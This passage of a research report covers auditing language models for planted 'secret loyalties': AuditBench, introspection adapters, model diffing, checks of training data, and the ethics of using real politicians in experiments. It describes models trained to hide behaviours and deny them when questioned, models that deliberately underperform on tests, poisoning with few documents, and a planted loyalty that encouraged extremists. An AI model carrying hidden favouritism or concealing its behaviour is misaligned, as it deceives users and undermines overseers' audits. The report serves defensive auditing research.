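Auditing a single model shows little about how well auditing works in general, so *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in one of four ways. All the models learned not to admit to the behaviour when asked. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to the subject of this report. Others include constant flattery, opposition to particular AI laws and uncritical praise of Anthropic researchers.

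An AI agent investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about what is hidden, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from tools in which a helper model wrote dozens of varied prompts and collected the replies. With the best of these, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

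Ordinary conversation revealed flattery, which appears in almost every reply. Sheshadri and colleagues note in a summary for Anthropic's website that such conversation often failed to reveal the preference for Russia, because that preference appears only in certain discussions. An auditor who asks only about recipes and computer code will not see it.

The models that favoured Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely discovered the favouritism by chatting. Having a model write the user's side of a conversation helped, because the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, a matched control, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

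However, agents with good evidence did not always reach the right answer. Agents neglected useful tools, and misleading output led them to look for faults that the models did not have. In one case, the agents had summaries that described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the hidden behaviour, but they mistook it for flattery. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had built the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real secretly loyal model would resemble.

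The scoring was generous, since the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. A real auditor may be looking at a model with nothing hidden in it, and AuditBench's main success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report hidden behaviour in such a model.

A newer method is meant to make a model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each of them report its behaviour. They tested the add-on on the AuditBench models, which they had not used to train it. With the add-on, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a fault in some of the AuditBench models, repeated their experiments and now report 58% for their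 own best tool.

The add-on's reports also contain mistakes. When Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests, it reported this fault in 33% of its answers about two models that had it and 15.8% of its answers about similar models that did not. On the rebuilt version of the Marks model, it revealed 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the objective that connected them. It also worked less well on behaviours already in the model when the researchers trained the add-on. This matters to outsiders, who usually receive only the finished product and have no earlier version to start from.

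### Comparing the internals of two models

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can break these down into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea, such as Taiwan or sarcasm. In work at Anthropic, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) used a method that learns the features of two models together and reserves some for each model alone. The method does not need a list of suspected biases, so it can find differences that nobody had thought to test for.

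Researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One feature found only in Qwen was tied to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

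Jiralerspong and Bricken then used prompts about other countries as controls. When they strengthened the features on these prompts, Qwen's answers still turned to the Chinese Communist Party and Llama's to American greatness. A general propaganda feature should produce Russian propaganda when the question is about Russia, so these features were each specific to one country. Altering the equivalent pattern in the other model had almost no effect. The researchers also found a Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so it is not really an independent second case.

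Most of the features that the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it as a first screening that other tests must confirm. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time they repeated the analysis, but the American feature and narrower Chinese features on Taiwan and Hong Kong were missing from some runs. They make no claim about how the features arose. A Party feature could come from deliberate fine-tuning or from a large amount of official news in the pretraining text.

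*A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes applying the same idea to individuals, by checking whether a model's internals give one person more influence over its actions than similar people have. It warns that such influence may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. A model trained on ten times as much text about Renck as about Hald will have more internal patterns connected with Renck, whether or not it favours her.

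Comparing two models may not always require access to their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read two models' answers and describe how they differed. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features. The result is encouraging for journalists and regulators, who can usually collect answers but can't inspect a company's model.

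### Checking the training data

When an employee has planted favouritism in a model, the training data may hold the best evidence of it, but that evidence can be hard to find. According to Banerjee and Aarne, research at Anthropic found that a few hundred malicious documents could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Suppose 250 such documents are scattered among ten million. A developer who reads 4,000 at random, the minimum for the manual check in China's safety standard, has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of them. Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case from 2025, in which a single security researcher placed text in public code collections that later weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1.

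A directed search of the training data works better than a random sample. An auditor who suspects that a model favours Renck can pull out every document that mentions her, do the same for Hald, and look for unusual differences in tone, origin or date. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a 2026 study, auditors who did not know whom the models favoured mostly failed when they could only question the models, but checks of the training data found the planted examples. Fine-tuning data are much smaller than pretraining data, so a company may be able to check all of them with software.

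Tests of a model's answers cannot show whether someone intended the favouritism, but records of who added each file, and when, would help to show this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers protect their logs against tampering and keep such records in a form that others can audit.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to catch than accidental *misalignment*, in which training gives a model goals that its developers did not intend. Most of his five reasons depend on someone having deliberately put the loyalty there.

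Anyone who plants a loyalty in a model has to use some method, and defenders can try the same method on their own models to learn what traces it leaves. Accidental favouritism has no planting method to copy. Banerjee makes only the weak claim that the means of planting a loyalty might also provide a means of detecting it. In AuditBench, tools that worked on models built in one way often failed on models built in another, so defenders would have to guess the right method.

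He also thinks that companies could concentrate on monitoring what people type. He expects a future plotter to tell an AI research system to do the technical work, and those instructions would have to be fairly plain. Monitoring a person's messages is also easier than monitoring the output of a very capable AI. But this assumes that the plotter delegates the work, when an employee can still edit training data directly. It also assumes that somebody independent reads the messages, which is doubtful if the plotter is the chief executive.

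Different companies' models are unlikely to share the same planted loyalty, so Banerjee suggests having them check one another. If three models summarise the same reports from Sarovia's provinces and only one leaves out the food shortages, the ministry knows which model to investigate. Such checks work less well for political favour than for sabotage. Waight and colleagues found that models from several companies lean the same way in Chinese, and a government can give the same order to every company in its territory. Models that agree may therefore share a bias. When two models disagree about whether Renck has governed well, that alone doesn't show which of them is slanted.

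Catching a plotter can also prevent the next attempt. A company can dismiss the employee and retrain the model, whereas an accidental fault may return in the next model because its causes remain. Banerjee admits that this is less true of foreign states, which can recruit someone else and are hard to prosecute. The same problem arises when the company's own government gave the order.

Finally, there are only so many people to whom someone would make a model loyal. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in powerful states and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes everyone with technical access. Auditors can test these people one by one, but they can't test every way a model might go wrong by accident. The sample sizes needed for matched controls support him up to a point. Going from 20 names to 2,000 raises the prompts needed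 per name from about 370 to 635 on each side of the comparison, so the total is large but within reach of automated testing.

Banerjee's list is too short for political favouritism, though. It omits parties and local candidates, and it would not include Renck, because Sarovia is neither a great power nor the home of a leading AI company. Even an auditor who has the right name must still ask about the subjects on which the favour appears. Banerjee himself says that easier does not mean easy. His argument depends on companies setting up the monitoring and record-keeping it describes, and he is not confident that they are doing so.

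## How should safety researchers use real politicians in experiments?

Auditors can only practise on a model with hidden favouritism if somebody builds one and decides whom it will favour. An invented leader such as Oda Renck would be the safest choice, since nobody can vote for her or attack her rivals. Some researchers have chosen a serving politician anyway, for scientific reasons.

### Why use a real figure at all?

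A language model's training data includes information about a real leader's coalition partners, rivals, donors and unfinished plans. The model can use it to infer that a steel subsidy would please her voters, or that a scandal in a certain ministry would damage a rival. It has no such information about an invented leader like Renck. Researchers could write a biography of Renck and give it to the model, but they would then be testing whether the model uses information they had supplied. The difference matters most for broad loyalties, where the model itself has to work out what would help the leader.

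How much a model already knows also seems to affect how easily someone can change its answers. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made small models speak either badly or well of one subject. The subjects were OpenAI, abortion and Joe Biden, who was then president. In the negative versions, the share of unfavourable answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that answers about abortion changed least because people had argued about it for decades, so the training data included a great deal about it, while OpenAI was fairly new. Three subjects are too few to establish this. But if they are right, answers about an invented leader would be the easiest to change, and an experiment that used one would exaggerate how easily someone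 could change a model's answers about a well-known president.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger found that auditors who could only question a model rarely discovered its loyalty to a real politician, even when they knew which politician to ask about, whereas checks of the training data exposed it. One less selective variant also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians, in 19 of 100 test conversations. It did this most for politicians who resembled the intended one. For one of them it happened in 9 of 17 conversations, and for another in none of 11. The numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger think the true total is closer to 13 than 19 because the judge model was too quick to see loyalty. Still, the pattern could appear only because the model knew which politicians were alike, so researchers who use an invented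 politician would have to invent similar ones to test for it.

Real names also make the auditor's job realistic. If the planted training examples are the only documents that mention an invented politician such as Oda Renck, an auditor who searches the data for unfamiliar names will find them at once. An auditor who instead works through a list of plausible principals would never reach Renck. A real president appears in thousands of innocent documents, which make the planted ones harder to find.

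When researchers test chatbots that the public already uses, they should name the leaders involved. The Oversight Board's study of refusals would have been useless if it had reported that some chatbots protect "Leader C", because readers need to know that Leader C is Xi Jinping. There is much less reason to print the name when researchers themselves make a model favour a politician, because readers then learn about auditing and nothing about the politician.

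### What can go wrong

A model that praises a serving president is ready to use in a campaign. If its makers put it online, the president's party can download it, and nobody can recall the copies. It would also work well as an ordinary assistant. On general requests, the models that Yan and colleagues had made biased against Biden scored 5.0 out of 10 for quality, and the unaltered model scored 5.1. Scores for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so GPT-4, which did the scoring, apparently detected the bias. But the researchers read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to recognise without checking other sources.

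Publishing a model's outputs can do harm. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user's extreme plans would help the chosen politician, and a carelessly chosen excerpt from such a conversation could serve as instructions. A model that attacks a politician may also falsely accuse her of crimes, and she may be able to sue researchers who repeat the accusation under their own names.

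Violent text also made the measurements less reliable. The judge model refused to score some parts of Lamerton and Roger's conversations, and 83% of the refusals that persisted came from conversations in which the loyalty should have shown. At worst, this hid about 3.5 percentage points of the loyalty. In audits where the auditor knew exactly what to look for, the smallest model without loyalty training gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, probably because it was bad at refusing extremists. A milder behaviour might have been easier to tell apart from ordinary faults.

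Researchers can look partisan even when they are not. Yan and colleagues built positive and negative versions for every subject, and two of their three subjects were not politicians. But the example in their abstract is an instruction to describe Biden negatively, and many people read only the abstract. A Democrat could take it as an attack, and a Republican could take the positive version as proof that labs are training chatbots to love Biden. Safety researchers need both parties to believe them when they report a real case.

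Using a real politician's name exposes that person to risks nobody asked them to accept. A search for their name may return a study about extremists, and if the model gets out, people may suspect that the politician ordered it. The model may also encourage the politician's opponents. When extremists who *opposed* the politician talked to Lamerton and Roger's less selective variant, it encouraged them in 39 of 100 conversations. It had apparently learned to encourage extreme acts concerning the politician, whichever side the user was on. Ethics committees mainly protect people who take part in a study, and a politician named in the training data is not a participant.

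### Five ways to choose a figure

When researchers invent a politician, such as Renck, they write every fact about her, so they can tell exactly which ones a model leaves out. But the model has no prior opinions of her and doesn't know who her friends are, and there are no ordinary documents about her to hide the planted ones among. An invented figure is good enough for checking that the experimental setup works and for questions that don't depend on the model's prior knowledge.

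**Dead politicians** are another option, because models already know about them. Any large model can discuss William Gladstone and Benjamin Disraeli, rival prime ministers of Victorian Britain, and each can serve as a matched control for the other. Neither will stand for election, and English and American law does not treat the dead as capable of being defamed. But Gladstone can no longer pass laws or award contracts, so a model can do little for him except write flattering essays. Dead politicians therefore suit studies of slanted writing but are nearly useless for studying models that take actions. Leaders who died more recently are riskier to use because they leave parties and families behind, and some countries protect a dead leader's reputation by law, as Turkey does for Atatürk.

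Researchers can avoid using a real politician by making a model favour a country instead. For AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some models a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and had them play an invented assistant, PRISM-4, from an invented company. Models have a lot of information about Russia's aims. But researchers must decide which answers serve Russia, and people disagree more about that than about whether an answer flatters its president. Great powers also have few comparable countries to use as controls. And the result would not show whether a model would side with a president against her own parliament, which is the case that matters most to people who worry about coups.

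**Naming a living politician** is the most realistic choice and the easiest for others to check, because they can repeat the experiment and judge whether the comparison politicians were a fair match. The risks described above apply in full.

Researchers can **anonymise a living politician** by replacing the name with a letter when they report the experiment. The model still uses what it knows about the politician, so the experiment is just as realistic, but readers can't check it. If "B" is far less famous than "A", a difference between their results may reflect fame, and nobody outside the team can tell. Readers may also be able to identify the politician, since a party, a date or a pronoun can narrow the field to two or three people.

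A real person might also agree to the role. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, came close to this when they gave other models a habit of praising the company's researchers. A retired politician could also volunteer. The model would have information about her old allies and rivals, though few of her interests would still be at stake.

| Study | Whom the planted favour concerned | What the models did | What the researchers published |
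|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Chosen names, with controversial examples deliberately avoided | Put a spin on summaries and other text | Their code |
| Yan and colleagues | Joe Biden, named while president, plus OpenAI and abortion | Criticised or praised the subject | The method, with an ethics statement that does not discuss the choice of Biden |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Russia | Subtly preferred its interests in policy discussions | Models, training data and the tools for making them, with no ethics statement in the main text |
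| Lamerton and Roger | A living politician, "A" | Encouraged extremists whose plans would help "A" | Training settings and audit instructions, with redacted excerpts |

None of the researchers in the table took every precaution. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept real controversies out of their examples, but they noted that the technique has no such limit, and anyone with their code can supply a name of their choice.

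### What Lamerton and Roger hid, and what they printed

Lamerton and Roger referred to the comparison politicians by letter, as they did with "A". They used four in one test and eight in another, and lettered the two groups separately, so a reader cannot match a politician across the two tests. In the instructions they reprint, they replaced the politician's name with a placeholder. They also removed identifying and harmful terms from their sample conversations. Where the model begins to help an extremist, they replaced its reply with a short description in brackets.

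Their earlier forum post about the same project was less careful. It named the politician, who was a sitting head of state, and one of the comparison politicians. It also printed more of the exchange with the extremist, including the model's first words of encouragement. Neither version printed the steps the model then suggested.

The redactions protect the politician, because someone who quotes the paper has no name to attach to the violence. They also protect readers, since an excerpt without a target or a plan is of little use to anyone who wants to carry out an attack. They don't hinder anyone who wants to build a similar model. The post named the politician but was more cautious about the method, offering details of the training data only on request, whereas the paper gives the data mixture and the settings. Lamerton and Roger could have withheld both the politician's name and part of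 the method.

Because the paper replaces the politicians' names with letters, its readers have to trust the researchers' judgment that the comparison was fair, whereas readers of the post could judge for themselves. A team can give readers much of what they need to judge by describing the politicians without identifying them, for instance by stating roughly how much text there is about each and whether each holds national office. It can also show the names to the journal's reviewers in confidence.

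Anonymity also works badly if the name is already public, because people copy it and anyone who saw it will know whom the letter stands for. A team that wants to keep a politician anonymous has to decide that before its first talk, forum post or shared file. In this case readers gained very little from the name, since the finding is about how well audits work and would matter as much with any comparable leader.

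### How much of the method should researchers publish?

A reader of *a research agenda for secret loyalties* commented that the work seemed "very dual use", meaning that the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. One of the agenda's authors, speaking personally, agreed and proposed that researchers build the loyal models and publish their studies of them, but not the methods used to make them. The author wanted defences to be mature before real attacks arrive, and knew no better way to achieve this than testing the defences on artificial cases.

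A weekend hackathon in July 2026 showed how this might work. Apart Research, which organises short research contests, ran the event, which was inspired by *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Together with Formation Research, Lamerton's organisation, it gave participants ready-made loyal models without telling them whom the models were loyal to. In *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, one participant reports that the model denied any loyalty when asked. The participant then gave it business scenarios that were identical except for the company's name, and it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The participant tested only one model, gives no sample sizes and says the method needs more research. But the test required only the finished model, with no account of how the organisers had made it.

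The case for openness is also strong. Yan and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that openly studying these weaknesses helps others build defences, and that an attacker would still need access to a developer's training data. Their paper supports the first claim, because it tests a defence alongside the attack. The defence, in which a model discards poor-quality training examples, reduced negative answers about Biden to about the ordinary level but worked less well against the models trained to praise him. Readers need to know what the attack was to judge these results.

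Secrecy can also make results impossible to interpret. In AuditBench, the auditing tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had built the models. If a team reports that auditors caught its loyal model half the time but won't say what kind of training it used, readers can't tell whether the auditors were good or the model was easy to catch. Secrecy hinders replication too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues could try earlier auditing methods on a rebuilt model only because they knew enough about the original to copy it.

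A compromise is possible because defenders and attackers need different information. Defenders interpreting a result need to know the stage at which the favouritism entered, the general kind of training, the size of the model and how well the auditors did. Attackers who want to copy the work quickly would like the exact settings and, above all, the data. A well-funded intelligence service can probably manage without these details, so withholding them mostly hinders activists, small parties and lone employees. That is still worth doing, because they are the most likely to want a chatbot that favours a particular local politician.

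If researchers handle requests for withheld material by email, they will tend to help people they know. An investigator in a small country may get no reply, even though hardly anyone else is testing chatbots in her language. It would be fairer for a journal or public institute to decide, using written criteria. Operational text about violence should not be shared at all, because a description can serve any scientific use it has.

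### Experiments on people

A loyal model that only other programs talk to cannot change anyone's mind. Once people read its answers, the researchers owe them something too.

Informed consent is easier to get in studies of openly persuasive chatbots, because researchers can tell participants in advance what the AI will try to do. Researchers studying hidden bias cannot reveal which way the model leans without spoiling the result. They usually ask people to consent to some details being withheld until the end, then explain everything and let participants withdraw their data.

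Telling participants afterwards that the chatbot was biased may not be enough, because the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested did not work. People who are told only that "the chatbot was biased towards President Renck" could go home still holding the opinion it gave them. A better explanation would include the facts the chatbot left out, such as the court ruling, and the researchers would then measure opinions again to see whether it worked.

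Researchers can also reduce the risk of influencing an election by ending a study well before it. The effects of these conversations mostly fade within months, so a study that ends half a year before the vote is much less likely to affect it than one that ends the week before.

A larger study gives a more reliable answer but exposes more voters to a biased chatbot. Suppose researchers expect a chatbot to raise ratings of Renck by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they need about 610 people in each of two groups. If they also record each person's rating before the conversation, and it has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, they need only about 220 in each group, so nearly 400 fewer people talk to the biased chatbot.

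Even a wasteful study would rarely decide a national election. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of Sarovia's presidential vote, a chatbot that favoured Renck would switch about eight of ten million votes if 2,000 people talked to it. The risk of changing the result is greater when researchers recruit everyone in one town before a council election that twenty votes could settle. Assigning equal numbers of participants to a chatbot for each candidate makes the expected effects roughly cancel. This doesn't help a participant who votes differently because a researcher misled her, so researchers still owe her an explanation before polling day.

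The best-known failure took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over 1,000 AI-written comments there without telling users. Some accounts posed as people with particular histories, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the study only after data collection had ended, and they made it public in April 2025.

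The researchers replied that they had checked the comments before posting them, that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Asking for consent could also have made the study less realistic, because people who sign up for a persuasion study may argue differently from people on a forum. But the university's ethics committee had already called the project exceptionally challenging and had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the study, which had involved more than a thousand arguments with unsuspecting people.

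A less realistic design was available, and OpenAI has used it to test its models on old posts from the same forum. Human raters compared the models' arguments with replies that people had written, so nobody in those discussions was talking to a machine without knowing it.

### One decision, from figure to release

Suppose a university team wants to know whether auditors would notice a model that drops unflattering facts about a leader from its news summaries.

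The team starts with Renck, a fictional leader. It writes fifty articles about her country, Sarovia, builds a model that leaves her court defeat out of its summaries, and checks that the scoring works. This takes little work and harms nobody. But the team decides it can't stop there, because real auditors would begin with a list of plausible leaders, and Renck wouldn't be on it. A dead prime minister won't work because the model summarizes current news, and using a country instead of a leader would turn the question into one about foreign policy. The team therefore needs a living leader, whom it will not name.

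A careful research team lists a dozen heads of government who appear often in the model's training data. It removes the leader of its own country, anyone who faces a national election within a year, and anyone whose critics go to prison, because a leaked transcript could endanger a participant in that country. It then picks one of the remaining names at random and uses four others as matched controls. If the name leaks, the team can show that it didn't choose anyone for political reasons. Before training begins, it files the list and the draw under seal with a research registry, so that it can't quietly swap the controls later.

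The team lets the model leave out true facts but not invent false ones, and the model does not discuss violence. Yan and colleagues took a similar approach in a second experiment, on computer code. To show that a model could slip unwanted lines into a program, they used a line that printed a joke word. The drawback of a harmless stand-in is that omission is a smaller wrong than incitement, and auditors who miss omissions might still catch incitement. The team accepts this because a covert promoter would also be likely to choose omission.

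The team recruits thirty auditors who cannot vote in the leader's country. In the consent form, the team tells them that some of the models may have a hidden political bias, and that it will reveal any bias at the end. Afterwards it gives each auditor the full articles, with the missing facts marked. The models stay on the university's machines throughout.

The team writes its publication rules before it sees any results, because a striking result would tempt it to share too much. The paper refers to the politician as "a serving head of government". It states that the bias was introduced during fine-tuning, describes the kind of training in general terms, and reports the approximate amount of text about each politician. Reviewers see everything, and the registry will share the settings with researchers who meet its published criteria. The team lets anyone download the version that favours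 Renck, which is nearly useless to a campaign, but does not release the version that favours the real leader and deletes it once the reviewers have finished. If the auditors found nothing, the team tells the large AI companies before it publishes, so that they can test their own models for the same omission.

Deleting the model prevents later researchers from re-examining it. Some people would keep it in secure storage instead, which is reasonable if the model only omits facts, but deletion seems better if it encourages violence.

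### A checklist

- **Try an invented figure before a real one.** It may answer the question, and if it doesn't, the trial will show what a real name would add.
- **If the favour is planted, don't publish the name.** The result concerns the audit, so readers lose little. Studies of chatbots already in public use should name the leaders.
- **Choose by lot from a list of comparable politicians.** Chance has no party, and the rest of the list provides the matched controls.
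- **Give the model the mildest behaviour that answers the question.** Violent text can hurt people, and it also made Lamerton and Roger's measurements less reliable.
- **Test the model on the politician's opponents as well as supporters.** A badly trained loyalty can end up encouraging attacks on the person it was meant to serve.
- **Settle names and redactions before the first public mention.** Nobody can anonymise a politician whom a forum post has already identified.
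- **Publish the kind of training and the audit results, and hold back the data and settings.** Defenders need the first two to interpret the study, and attackers gain most from the others.
- **Get consent, supply the missing facts afterwards, and stay well clear of elections.** A general warning may not undo the bias, and its effects fade over months.
- **Treat an ethics committee's doubts as a reason to change the design.** The Zurich team was free to ignore them, and ended up with nothing it could publish.
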